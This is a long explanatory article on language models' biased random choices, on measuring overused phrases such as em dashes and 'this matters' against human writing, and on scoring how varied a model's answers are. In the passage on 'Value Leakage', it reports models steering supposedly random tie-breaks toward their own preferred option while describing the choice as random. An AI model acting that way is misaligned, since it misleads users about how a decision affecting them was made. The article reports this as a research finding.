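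Post-training reliably concentrates the distribution, but in Ansari's results it often also changed which number was most likely. Sharpening the base model's existing preferences, as a low temperature does, would have left the ranking unchanged. In Llama 3.1 8B the most likely number went from 25 to 14, and in Gemma 3 1B from 30 to 15. Qwen3-1.7B started with 17 as its most likely number, at 18%, and ended with 99% on 15 and almost nothing on 17. The base model's preferences are therefore not enough to predict which number will be most likely after post-training.

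Ansari also checked the parts of Kubovy and Psotka's conjecture one by one:

- **Ends of the range.** Base models returned the lowest and highest numbers 30–60% as often as the average number in between. Post-trained models almost never returned them.
- **Odd numbers.** A clear majority of post-trained models favoured odd numbers only on the range from 1 to 100, where 27 of 33 conditions did. The comparison left out multiples of five and each model's favourite, which would otherwise have exaggerated the effect.
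- **The midpoint.** Models mostly did not avoid it. From 1 to 5, the usual answer was 3.

The clearest change, which the conjecture doesn't mention, was in multiples of ten. When picking from 1 to 100, base models chose them 92% as often as expected from a uniform draw, while post-trained models almost never chose them. Ansari treats this avoidance as having no counterpart in the human studies, but those studies mostly asked for single digits, where it could hardly have appeared. Coronado-Blázquez cites a survey of 200,000 people by the YouTube channel Veritasium, in which the least popular numbers from 1 to 100 were multiples of ten. Viewers of a science channel are not a random sample, but people may well avoid round numbers too.

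The two explanations are compatible. Models have a mild human-like preference before post-training, and post-training then makes one number nearly certain, sometimes a different one. The post-training data might also contain human choices of random numbers, though Ansari did not test this.

A neural network can make a fair choice. Bongard, a model trained to make decisions, gives heads and tails a probability of 0.500 each and stays close to even across 18 questions of this kind.

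### Drawing the number outside the model

Having an ordinary program make the draw does not always solve the problem. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python code, the models called the standard random-number function, but the answers still came out the same. The function computes its output from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same output. The environment that ran the code apparently started with the same seed every time.

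Telling the models to take the seed from the clock fixed this for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 models sometimes left out the necessary line of code. Calls made at almost the same moment could also produce certain numbers more often, because they read nearly the same time from the clock. Gu and colleagues suggest giving models a generator that keeps running between calls instead of restarting with each one.

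A working generator solves only part of the problem if the model also decides what to do with the result. Foster told six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to choose an option with a stated probability, from 1% to 99%. None did so reliably without a tool, even when they could see their earlier choices. Given a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, they followed the stated probabilities closely.

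In the game, the models had to work out the probabilities themselves. One player wins a larger prize by matching the other's choice, and the other player wins a larger prize by not matching. If the first player's prize for matching on one option is raised, that player should still pick it half the time, because the opponent could exploit any other share. With reasoning on and no tool, the six models picked the option with the raised prize in 95% or more of replies when that prize was largest. People had done the same in 96% of cases in an earlier experiment. Most of the models remained exploitable even with the tool, because a perfect random number generator can't correct a badly chosen strategy.

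In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to break a tie for a user by choosing at random between two leisure activities. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often chose the activity they had rated higher in a separate conversation, and a bias remained when they had a tool that returned the current time. Most answers still presented the choice as random. The bias could remain even with the tool if the model sees the time before deciding which activity an even number stands for.

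Another option is to draw a random number beforehand and put it in the prompt. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.6394 and seven colours: red, green, blue, yellow, purple, pink and black. The model multiplied 0.6394 by 7 to get 4.48, dropped the decimals and counted from zero, which gave purple. Models are much better at this calculation, which involves no randomness, than at picking at random. Qwen3 models with 4 billion or more parameters passed a test of uniformity on ten digits. Sampling from a bell curve required at least 8 billion parameters, because the conversion is harder.

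This method's weaknesses are that it requires extra reasoning and the model may make an arithmetic mistake. If the list of options is fixed, the program that draws the number can avoid both problems by also looking up the option. The prompt can then name that option, for example by telling the model to write about purple.

### Making randomness from text

Someone with only a chat window may not be able to run a program first. Gu and colleagues found that models also choose some seeds more often than others, so asking the model to invent a seed doesn't work well on its own.

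*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) gets around this with a longer seed. Its prompt tells the model to write a random string of characters and then use the whole string to make the choice. The simpler of the two usual methods is to add up the characters' numeric codes, divide by the number of options and keep the remainder. For the string "k7P", the codes are 107, 55 and 80, which add up to 242. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, so in a game of rock, paper, scissors (numbered 0, 1 and 2) the model plays scissors. The other method, a rolling hash, also weights each character by its position. Models often use it when the options should have unequal probabilities.

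Adding works because the biases of the separate characters tend to cancel. If the characters are independent and the number of options *M* is prime, the total variation distance of the choice from uniform is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{M-1}}{2}\prod_{i=1}^{n} 2d_i$$

where *n* is the length of the string and *d* is each character's own distance from uniform, measured on its remainder. With three options and 16 characters, each off by 0.2, the bound is about 0.0000003. Counts from a limited number of calls would still vary by chance, as they would with real dice.

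Misaki and Akiba tested their method on five models, using coin tosses and similar choices in sets of 100 calls. They measured the gap between the answers and the target distribution with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. On a coin that should land tails 70% of the time, the method reduced DeepSeek-R1's divergence from 0.070 to 0.0015. A random number generator scored 0.0019, so the difference from true randomness was too small to detect. On a nine-way choice, GPT-4o's divergence fell from 0.290 to 0.034, still above the generator's 0.014. In rock, paper, scissors against ten programs designed to exploit patterns, the method kept the average score near zero, while a model simply told to play randomly lost.

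Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often get the arithmetic wrong. Larger ones sometimes use only the first character, which loses most of the benefit. The characters may also be far from independent. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B kept writing strings that began with "K7mP9xQ2". When they asked Kimi K2.5 for random strings from 95 permitted characters, it used only 29 of them.

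Their own method, dual-seed comparison, tries to cancel the bias by using two strings:

1. The model writes two strings of 16 characters and shuffles each one.
2. It compares them position by position, and writes 1 if the first string's character has the higher code and 0 otherwise.
3. It reads the 16 ones and zeros as a binary number.
4. It divides that number by 65,536, which gives a value from 0 up to 1.
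5. It converts the value to the distribution that the user asked for.

If both characters at a position come independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the higher one, however lopsided that distribution is. Only ties cause a bias, because they always count as 0. The probability of a 1 is therefore (1 − γ)/2, where γ is the probability that the two characters match. If γ is 4%, the probability of a 1 is 48%.

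Guo and colleagues tested dual-seed comparison against direct requests and String Seed of Thought on five models and five continuous distributions. Dual-seed comparison had the smallest maximum gap from the target in 24 of the 25 combinations. These tests somewhat favor it, since Misaki and Akiba designed String Seed of Thought mainly for choices from a list. But dual-seed comparison also did better on such a choice. When Qwen3.5-9B wrote multiple-choice questions, it put 64% of the correct answers at C after a direct request and 38% with String Seed of Thought. With a simplified version of dual-seed comparison, every letter got between 24% and 26%.

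The best of the three methods was still not accurate enough for some models. In samples of 200, a perfect generator would keep the maximum gap below 0.096 about 95% of the time. On average, Qwen3.5-27B stayed below 0.096 for all five distributions, but Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.5 did not for any of them. Arithmetic errors were only part of the problem. MiniMax-M2.5 got the comparison step right less than a quarter of the time, but its mistakes in the later steps usually changed the overall distribution only slightly.

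Most of the remaining error came from the strings. On numbers between 0 and 1, Claude Opus 4.6 had a gap of 0.342 with its original strings, 0.137 after it shuffled them, and 0.055 when Guo and colleagues replaced them with strings from an ordinary random-number program. Misaki and Akiba had found that strings from outside the model sometimes did slightly worse than its own, perhaps because the model found them harder to work with, but in their test the model also did the arithmetic, while here a program did it. Dual-seed comparison takes many more tokens than a direct answer, and Guo and colleagues warn against using it for passwords, keys or anything else an attacker might try to guess.

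## Finding the words and phrases a model overuses

Unlike a random number, ordinary prose has no correct distribution, so testers have to compare model text with human writing. The overuse ratio is the rate of a word or pattern in model text divided by its rate in comparable human text. Most mistakes come from using human text that isn't comparable.

### Computing the ratio

1. Collect human texts of the kind the model will write, preferably from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.
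2. Have the model write on the same topics at a similar length. A common method is to give it a summary of each human text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) instead matched each pair of articles by title and subtitle.
3. Count single words, short phrases and frames in both sets. A frame is a pattern with an open slot, such as "why _ matters".
4. Divide each count by the amount of text, then divide the model's rate by the human rate.
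5. Set aside items that occur in only a few texts, and read examples of the rest in context.

In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) cut 100,000 English news sentences in half, gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves, and compared 12 tokens of each continuation with 12 tokens of the real second half. "Emphasize" appeared in 16 of the human halves and 5,180 of the model's. The two sets are the same size, so the overuse ratio is 5,180/16, or about 324.

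"Additionally" appeared in none of the human halves and 421 of the model's, and dividing by zero gives no answer. Juzek's solution is to add one half to every count:

$$R = \frac{(c_M + \tfrac{1}{2})/(N_M + 1)}{(c_H + \tfrac{1}{2})/(N_H + 1)}$$

Here *c* is the number of texts that contain the word, *N* is the number of texts, and the subscripts stand for model and human. The ratio for "additionally" is then 421.5/0.5, or 843, while "emphasize" drops slightly to 314. (Juzek reports the logarithms, 6.74 and 5.75.)

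The ratio of 843 is partly an artefact of adding 0.5 to the counts, since adding 1 would have given 422. A word that people use about three times in 100,000 such texts would be missing from 5% of samples of that size, so the data support a ratio of at least about 140. Small human counts also make ratios unreliable, though to a lesser extent. "Captivated" appeared once in the human halves and 94 times in the model's, but the true ratio could plausibly be below 20.

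Some researchers drop phrases that never appear in the human text. This avoids infinite ratios, but it may also remove the phrases most characteristic of the model. Listing them separately with their raw counts is better. Juzek also requires a word to appear at least 20 times in the model's text, so that words the model used only once or twice don't top the list.

### How a bad comparison creates false tells

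Whether a model appears to overuse a feature can depend on which human text it is compared with. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted em dashes in essays by twelve models and in eight published human essays. GPT-4.1 used 10.62 per 1,000 words, 3.3 times the human average of 3.23. But the individual human essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so GPT-4.1's rate was 32 times the lowest human rate and about 40% below the highest.

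Topic can also make a word look overused. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) looked for words that had suddenly become more common in biomedical abstracts. One word they found for 2016 was "mitogenome", which came mostly from a single journal, *Mitochondrial DNA*. In *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, Lee (2026) describes a larger error of this kind. Some words seemed 30 times too frequent in a year before ChatGPT existed, because the mix of journals and the headings inside abstracts had changed.

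Published figures may contain such errors too. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* reports that words typical of AI, such as "delve" and "testament", more than doubled on English webpages between 2023 and 2026. Most of the increase came in the first six months, when the rate rose from 11.9 to 21.4 per 10,000 words. In that time, the share of .com pages with signs of AI authorship rose by only about one percentage point. Roughly one word in twelve on those extra pages would have to be one of these typical AI words to explain the jump, so a change in the mix of sampled pages seems more likely.

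Lee checks the method by running the whole procedure on text where it should find no overuse. For Korean abstracts, that meant treating years before ChatGPT as if they were the years under study. Someone with a single human corpus can split it in two and compare the halves. If many phrases appear twice as often in one half as in the other, a ratio of 2 between model and human text is weak evidence of overuse.

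A search through tens of thousands of phrases will also find some high ratios by chance. Lee therefore chose the marker words using half of the journals and measured them in the other half. Researchers can do the same with model text by choosing the overused phrases from half of the topics and reporting their ratios from the other half.

### The Graphite study

The largest published list of tells comes from Graphite, a company that sells search marketing. Its September 2026 study, *AI Tells* (Druck and colleagues, 2026), compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 model articles on the same topics, 10,000 from each of nine models. The human articles all predate ChatGPT. The models rewrote the articles from summaries, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Opus 5.5 любить повторювати користувачам «це важливо»* (Сизов, 2026). Graphite counts a word, phrase or frame as a tell if a model uses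 it at least twice as often as people do and it passes minimum frequency limits. A frame is a phrase with open slots, each of which can hold up to three words.

Graphite found nearly 13,000 tells across the nine models it studied. The figure in its page description, "more than 7,000", covers only the three newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One habit can produce several tells, so neither figure is a count of separate habits. For example, an article that contains "why this matters" adds to the counts for both "this matters" and "why _ matters".

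About 65% of the tells are specific to one model family. Astra overuses corrections such as "not simply", Opus 5 overuses superlatives such as "single most", and Gemini overuses formal transitions such as "furthermore". The cut-off probably exaggerates the separation, since a phrase used at 2.1 times the human rate in one family and 1.9 times in another would count as unique to the first. But Juzek also found large differences using a method without such a cut-off. The ranking of GPT-4.1-mini's overused words correlated at 0.85 with Claude Haiku's ranking but only 0.46 with Gemini's. The rankings from two GPT runs on different samples correlated at 0.96.

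Graphite's *AI Tells: Opus 5.5 Update* (1 October 2026) added Claude Opus 5.5. The model's strongest tells include "this matters", which it uses at 116 times the human rate, and "is more than a _ it", at 98 times.

Dellinger (2026), in *'This Matters'*, advises readers to take Graphite's study "with a grain of salt" because a marketing company produced it. Some caution is reasonable, since Graphite helps clients publish on the web and gains from attention to the topic. But it has no obvious reason to prefer one phrase over another, and it has released the articles and the counts, so anyone can check them.

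The study's design limits the results more than its sponsor does. Franzen (2026) explains in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that every model received the same prompt, which neither asked for a human style nor warned against known signs of AI writing. The ratios therefore describe how these models write web articles by default, and may be quite different for emails or fiction. Graphite's score for "mannered prose", meaning metaphor and flourish where a direct statement would do, needs even more caution because Claude Opus 5, one of the models being compared, assigned the scores.

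### The Economist's comparison

*How to spot AI writing* (The Economist, July 2026) used the newspaper's own articles as the human text. Its journalists gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok AI-written summaries of those articles and asked them to write new versions without using the web. The comparison covered 55,940 sentences and 1.2 million words. To avoid mistaking the newspaper's house style for human style, the journalists also compared the model texts with text from three American news organisations and extracts from hit novels published between 1950 and 2022.

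Compared with the human writers, the models used more long words such as "significant" and "consequences", more nouns made from verbs, and fewer commas and semicolons. Their most overused word was "and". This must have been measured by something other than a high ratio of model use to human use, because "and" is too common in human text for a model to use it 100 times as often. Ranking words by ratio brings out rare words, while ranking them by the difference between the two rates brings out common ones. A tester should check both rankings, because a reader might never notice a few extra uses of "and" per page.

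The models' light punctuation is probably due in part to the study's conditions. The Economist attributes it partly to the models' failure to quote experts, but they had only a summary to work from and no access to the web, so they could not have quoted anyone without inventing the quotation.

The Economist also found that models write long sentences and rarely break them up with short ones, whereas the blog post *Various LLM Smells* criticizes runs of short sentences. The type of text may explain the difference. The ratings site Arena found that sentences in chat replies averaged 12.1 words for Claude Opus 5 and 10.0 for Opus 5.5, according to IT之家's *AI写作特征减少* (2026), a Chinese news report. A list of tells from news articles may therefore be of little use for checking chat.

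### "Delve"

"Delve" became the best-known sign of language model writing through research on scientific papers. For their main measurement, Kobak and colleagues used more than 15 million abstracts from PubMed, the database of biomedical research, without generating any model text. They fitted a straight line to each word's frequency in the years before ChatGPT, then extended the line and compared it with the word's actual frequency. They called the surplus "excess vocabulary". Words such as "delve", "underscore" and "intricate" rose far above their lines, and the researchers estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024.

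The step from a surplus to a share of papers is simple algebra. Suppose a fraction β of papers involved a model, *p* is the share of human-written papers that contain a word, and *m* is the same share for model-assisted papers. The observed share *q* is then (1 − β)*p* + β*m*. Nobody knows *m*, but it can't be more than 1, so

$$\beta \ge \frac{q - p}{1 - p}$$

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) illustrates this with "these", a word few readers would find suspicious. It appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, when the earlier trend predicted 33%. Dividing the 17-point excess by the 67% of abstracts expected not to contain the word implies that authors used a model on at least 25% of abstracts. The estimate for that month was 89% when using sets drawn from 379 marker words and counting the main sections of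 each paper.

Like the earlier study, this assumes that people without a model would have kept to the old trend. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that some people may copy the models' words while others avoid them, and they don't know which effect is stronger. Both effects seem to have occurred with "delve". Lee summarises research which found that the word became less frequent in papers after it became notorious, while less famous markers kept rising. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that "delve" rose abruptly in podcasts and academic talks after ChatGPT's release. The Economist reports that current models no longer use the word much.

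Measuring excess vocabulary is a good way to study how models have changed a body of literature. Matched texts are better for testing a single model. Excess vocabulary is too indirect for that, because it mixes the output of many models with human editing and imitation.

### The em dash

Language models differ in how often they use em dashes. In essays Freeburg had them write, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.09 em dashes per 1,000 words and DeepSeek V3 used 6.95, but two Llama models from Meta used none. When Freeburg asked for plain prose without headings, bullet points or bold text, those features almost disappeared, but GPT-4.1 still used 9.1 em dashes per 1,000 words.

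Several groups then measured a steep drop in the second half of 2026. The third row below comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis, as reported in 爱范儿's Chinese technology article *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026).

| Measured by | Type of text | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | Web articles | Opus 5: 2.92 per 1,000 words | Opus 5.5: 0.015 per 1,000 words |
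| Arena | Chat replies | Opus 5: 15.2 per 1,000 words | Opus 5.5: 0.8 per 1,000 words |
| Artificial Analysis | Answers to 900 questions | Fable 5.1: 6.4 per answer | Fable 5.2: about 0.05 per answer |

Opus 5 used five times as many dashes in chat as in articles. Its rate in Graphite's articles was close to the human rate, so anyone who tested only articles would have missed the problem in chat, where it used one dash every 66 words. The Artificial Analysis figures are per answer, and Fable 5.2's answers are 43% shorter than its predecessor's, but the shorter length explains only a small part of the drop in those figures.

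OpenAI's models changed in the same direction. Astra uses dashes 88% less often than Graphite's human articles do. A dash in a recent text is therefore slight evidence that neither Astra nor Opus 5.5 wrote it.

The web does not yet reflect these changes. Pew found 5.8 em dashes per 10,000 words on English webpages in January 2023 and 11.2 in January 2026. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) documents a rise in em dashes in medical preprints, and *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) documents one in US congressional press releases. Text from older models stays online long after the models change, and readers base their suspicions on it.

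Removing the dash also did not guarantee more natural writing. When Artificial Analysis compared Fable 5.2 with its predecessor for natural expression, it estimated that the new model would win only 25% of the time. Fable 5.2 had changed in other ways too, so the missing dashes may have had nothing to do with the result.

### "Not X but Y"

*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) gives the example "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Epanorthosis is the classical name for correcting one's own words, often to replace them with something stronger. Cicero used it against Catiline, saying that the man lives and then correcting himself to say that he even comes into the Senate. In the version that annoys readers of model text, nobody had proposed the idea being rejected.

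Boggia counted three forms of contrast ("not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and the two-sentence version) in human texts and in texts by three Claude models of different sizes. The prompts named a genre and never mentioned these forms.

| Genre | Human, per 10,000 words | Claude, per 10,000 words | Overuse ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
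| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

The models overused the figure in speeches and underused it in informal answers. Only those two differences reached the usual significance threshold, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.05. With seven genres tested, at least one such result would appear by chance about 30% of the time, so Boggia calls the findings suggestive. The human speeches include Lincoln's and Jefferson's, so that comparison is also between writing from different centuries.

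A more serious problem is that the program may count different things in the two columns. Boggia had people check an Italian version of the detector by hand. Real self-corrections made up 82% of its hits in model text but only 17% in human text, because people mostly use the same words for ordinary contrasts. Nobody has checked the English detector in this way. If its error rates were similar, the corrected ratio would be about 11 for oratory and about 0.8 for informal answers. The overuse in oratory would then be much greater than the table shows, and most of the underuse in informal answers would disappear.

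Boggia's genre results are consistent with the higher figures from other studies. Druck and colleagues measured both wider and narrower patterns than Boggia did, in a different kind of text. They found that Astra uses corrective phrases in general, including "rather than" and "not just", 12 times as often as people do, and that Opus 5 uses "less like a _ and more like" about 105 times as often. The Economist found more "not X but Y" and similar devices in ChatGPT and Claude than in human writing or the other models.

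Boggia also tested ways to reduce the rate in Italian, where human rates are about 14 per 10,000 words for oratory and 12 for argument. Two of the methods use an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can train and attach without changing the rest of the model.

| Method | Before, per 10,000 words | After |
|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction, oratory | 39.6 | 10.9 |
| One-line instruction, argument | 56.9 | 17.2 |
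| One-line instruction, promotional text | 32.3 | 16.8 |
| Write six versions, keep the one with the fewest | 59.9 | 20.9 |
| Rewrite the draft in a second pass | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| Adapter from supervised fine-tuning | 75.4 | 1.7 |
| Adapter from preference training (DPO) | 60.3 | 68.9 |

The instruction told the model to write affirmatively and avoid the contrast pattern. It is free to use and brought the pattern roughly to human levels in oratory and argument, while the rewrite and the adapter from supervised fine-tuning reduced it too far. Boggia argues that the target should be the human rate for each genre, since contrast has legitimate uses, and this seems right. At 75% strength, the adapter gave a rate of 12.3 for argument, almost exactly the human rate, but removed the pattern from oratory completely. At 25%, it increased the rate in promotional text from 68.5 to 96.0.

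These are small pilots, and the human rate for argument comes from a single author, the eighteenth-century jurist Cesare Beccaria. Boggia measured only how often the figure occurred and did not systematically check whether the texts kept their meaning or read better. A model could also lower its count by switching to a related pattern. Something like that may have happened with Opus 5.5. According to Сизов, it now avoids "it's not X, it's Y" but still tends to write that something is more than X.

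### Do tells fade or change?

The Economist concludes that model writing gets closer to human prose with every update, but Druck and colleagues conclude that its tells change between versions without going away. They disagree partly about which tells to count.

The best-known tells of AI writing are fading. Graphite tracks 11 of them, including formulaic endings and words that readers associate with AI. Their combined strength in separating Claude from human writers fell by 53% between Opus 4 and Opus 5.5. Astra uses well-known tells 29% less often than people do. Druck suspects that developers target such features deliberately, and Freeburg reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged adjusting ChatGPT's use of the em dash.

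A list of famous tells is a biased measure of progress, though, because it consists of habits that readers noticed in older models. If each new model dropped some habits at random and picked up an equal number of others, its score on the old list would still improve. A fair test has to search each version for tells from scratch, as Graphite does.

The number of tells Graphite found in Claude fell from 3,746 in Opus 4 to 3,059 in Opus 4.6, 2,666 in Opus 5 and 2,548 in Opus 5.5, a total drop of 32%. Graphite also measures how far a model's overall word use diverges from human writing, and this fell from 0.064 in Opus 5 to 0.052 in Opus 5.5. For GPT, divergence rose from 0.101 in GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.109 in Astra, which has around 3,700 tells, slightly more than Sol. Astra is also further from human writing than the much older GPT-4.1, so The Economist's "every update" is too strong, although the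 article was published before Astra's release.

In both families, many tells change from one model to the next. Sol and Astra each have around 3,700 tells. They share roughly 2,300, which is only 45% of the tells found across the two models. About 1,400 of Astra's tells, more than a third, were not present in Sol. Sol uses "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra uses "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Among the Claude models, "is genuinely" is 26 times as common in Opus 5 as in Opus 5.5, while "can help you" is eight times as common in Opus 5.5. Some habits last for only a few versions, as "goblin" did in OpenAI's models.

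Juzek's results seem to show more stability. GPT-4.1-mini's ranking of overused words correlated at 0.86 to 0.96 with the rankings from four earlier GPT models, going back to GPT-3.5 Turbo. But a correlation over more than a thousand words can stay high even as dozens of conspicuous phrases appear or disappear. Juzek also looked at single words in half-sentences of news, where a model has little room for a phrase like "looking ahead".

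Lee found that the marker words in Korean abstracts also changed between 2025 and 2026, as new model generations appeared. Broad preferences may last longer than the words that express them. Juzek found verbs meaning "emphasize" among the 200 most overused words in 24 of 34 languages, and Opus 5.5 uses the phrases "this matters" and "why _ matters" for much the same purpose.

Both conclusions therefore have some support, because well-known tells are fading in the newest models but others are replacing many of them. Claude now has fewer tells in total than it used to, but GPT doesn't. Anyone who gives a model a list of phrases to avoid should recompute the list for each new version, because an old list will mostly forbid phrases the model has stopped using.

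### Why one phrase says little about who wrote a text

The probability that a model wrote a page containing an overused phrase depends on the phrase's overuse ratio, how common model text is, and which model people use, so even a ratio of 116 isn't proof of authorship. Pew found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English webpages in July 2026. Suppose one page in ten is model-written, and a page contains a phrase with an overuse ratio of 2, Graphite's threshold for a tell. The odds that a model wrote the page rise from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of 18%.

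For "this matters", with a ratio of 116, the same calculation gives a probability of 93%. That assumes Opus 5.5 wrote all the model text on the web. If it wrote a tenth of that text, and other models used the phrase at the human rate, the average ratio would be 12.5 and the probability 58%. If people have also picked up the phrase and now use it twice as often as before ChatGPT, the probability falls to 41%. The true values are unknown, and the ratio comes from one prompt and one kind of article.

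The absence of a phrase is also weak evidence that a person wrote a text, because any given tell is missing from most model texts. A long human text will contain many tells by chance. Graphite's list for Opus 5.5 includes "meaningful", "steady" and "in practice", which people have always used. The Economist compares calling a text machine-written because of "delve" to attributing one to Jane Austen because of "imprudence".

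Several tells are stronger evidence of model writing than one, as long as they are separate habits. "This matters" and "why this matters" in the same sentence should count as one tell. Even with several separate tells, the author may be a person who reads a lot of model text or who had a model polish their draft.

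## Measuring how alike a model's separate answers are

A model could avoid every known tell and still give all its users the same story. To check for this, a tester has to decide which parts of the model's answers should differ, then compare the answers with one another.

Dhingra contrasts factual questions with brainstorming, but points out that a single request can call for both consistency and variety. Answers about managing severe chronic pain, for example, should all give the same medical facts and warnings about dangerous doses, but should offer a wide range of treatments. A single similarity score would combine desirable and undesirable similarity. Most tests use stories, poems and metaphors because these have far fewer parts that must stay the same.

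### Four measures

The simplest measure counts shared words. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of distinct words that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Researchers usually leave out function words such as "the" and "upon" when they count shared words. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) includes two haiku about prison. OLMo 3.1 32B's opens with "Cold stone walls confine" and Llama 3.2 3B's with "Cold steel walls confine". The poems have 12 and 10 content words and share three, "cold", "walls" and "confine". That leaves 19 different words, so the similarity is 3/19, or 0.16. Most readers would probably call the poems more alike than this score suggests.

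Comparing word counts can understate or overstate how alike two answers are. "Time is a river that carries us to the sea" and "The hours flow past like a stream" express the same idea but score 0 because they share no content words. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" score 1, although they describe different events.

Collision probability suits short answers that are either the same or different, such as names. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, compute it as

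$$C = \frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

where *N* is the number of characters and *c* is how many of them have a given name. The chance of drawing an Elara first is *c*/*N*, and the chance that the next character is also an Elara is (*c* − 1)/(*N* − 1). Suppose twenty characters include six Elaras, four Eliases and ten people with unique names. The sum is 6 × 5 + 4 × 3 = 42, and 42/380 is 11%. In stories from 20 models, Mozo Quesada and colleagues found an average of 7.3%, which is what a fair draw from about 14 names would give.

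The sum of squared shares, used in the random-number tests, would give 15.5% for the same twenty characters because it also counts each character as a match for itself. The difference is negligible with hundreds of answers, but twenty unique names would score 5% even though none of them repeats.

For longer texts, researchers mostly use sentence embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a list of hundreds of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. Texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common. Embedding distance is one minus that cosine. This method can match "the river" with "the stream" even though the words differ.

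Its weakness is that the arrows also depend on length, format and topic. In a pilot with free-form answers, *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) found that a measure of this kind made the Chinese model ernie-4.5 look like the most original of the group, but only because its answers were wordier and laid out differently. When Parikh asked for one-word answers, ernie-4.5 was more conventional than most. Embedding models also differ in their scales, so a similarity score of 0.8 may mean quite different things from one model to another.

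The fourth measure, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, turns similarities into an effective number of different answers:

1. Fill a table with the similarity of every pair among *n* answers, with 1 for each answer compared with itself.
2. Divide the table by *n* and compute its eigenvalues *λ*, which add up to one. Roughly, each eigenvalue is the share of one independent kind of answer.
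3. Take the exponential of their entropy:

$$VS = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

Identical answers score 1, and *n* completely different answers score *n*. If every pair is either identical or completely different, the score equals the effective number of options given by the entropy formula for random numbers.

The average similarity of all pairs is easier to compute, but it changes less with each added idea when there are already many. If a model spreads its answers evenly over two unrelated ideas, the average dissimilarity between answers is 0.5. It rises to 0.75 with four ideas and only 0.875 with eight, while the Vendi score goes from 2 to 4 to 8. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds variants of the score that give more weight either to duplicates or to rare items.

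The Vendi score is only as reliable as the similarities in the table. For two answers with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. The prison haiku have a Jaccard similarity of 0.16, which gives a score of 1.97, close to the maximum of 2. If an embedding model had given them a similarity of 0.8, the score would be 1.38.

All four measures ignore quality, and a model that wrote random letters would do very well on them.

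### The same answer in other words

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as one.

In one example, they asked GPT-4o for the best car to get in 2023. All five printed answers recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid, each in different words. Eight people named eight different cars. Asked to name a grey filly living in the mountains, GPT-4o suggested Silver Mist, Silvermist (twice), Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. The people suggested Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg.

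To apply the rule at scale, Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and trained a small model on 1,000 of them. On the other 100, its labels matched the human ones 79% of the time according to the paper's main text, or 71% according to its appendix. That is accurate enough to distinguish models with very different scores, but not to make a difference of a few tenths reliable.

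They then collected ten independent answers from each of 20 models to each of 1,100 requests, most of which came from real ChatGPT users. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility (maximum 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
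| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

The utility score combines variety with quality. It assumes that after each answer, the user has a 0.8 probability of asking for another. A repeated answer adds nothing to the score, and a separate model rates the new ones. A system that gave one perfect answer ten times would score 2.24, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored barely higher. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most varied answers, but many of them were evidently poor.

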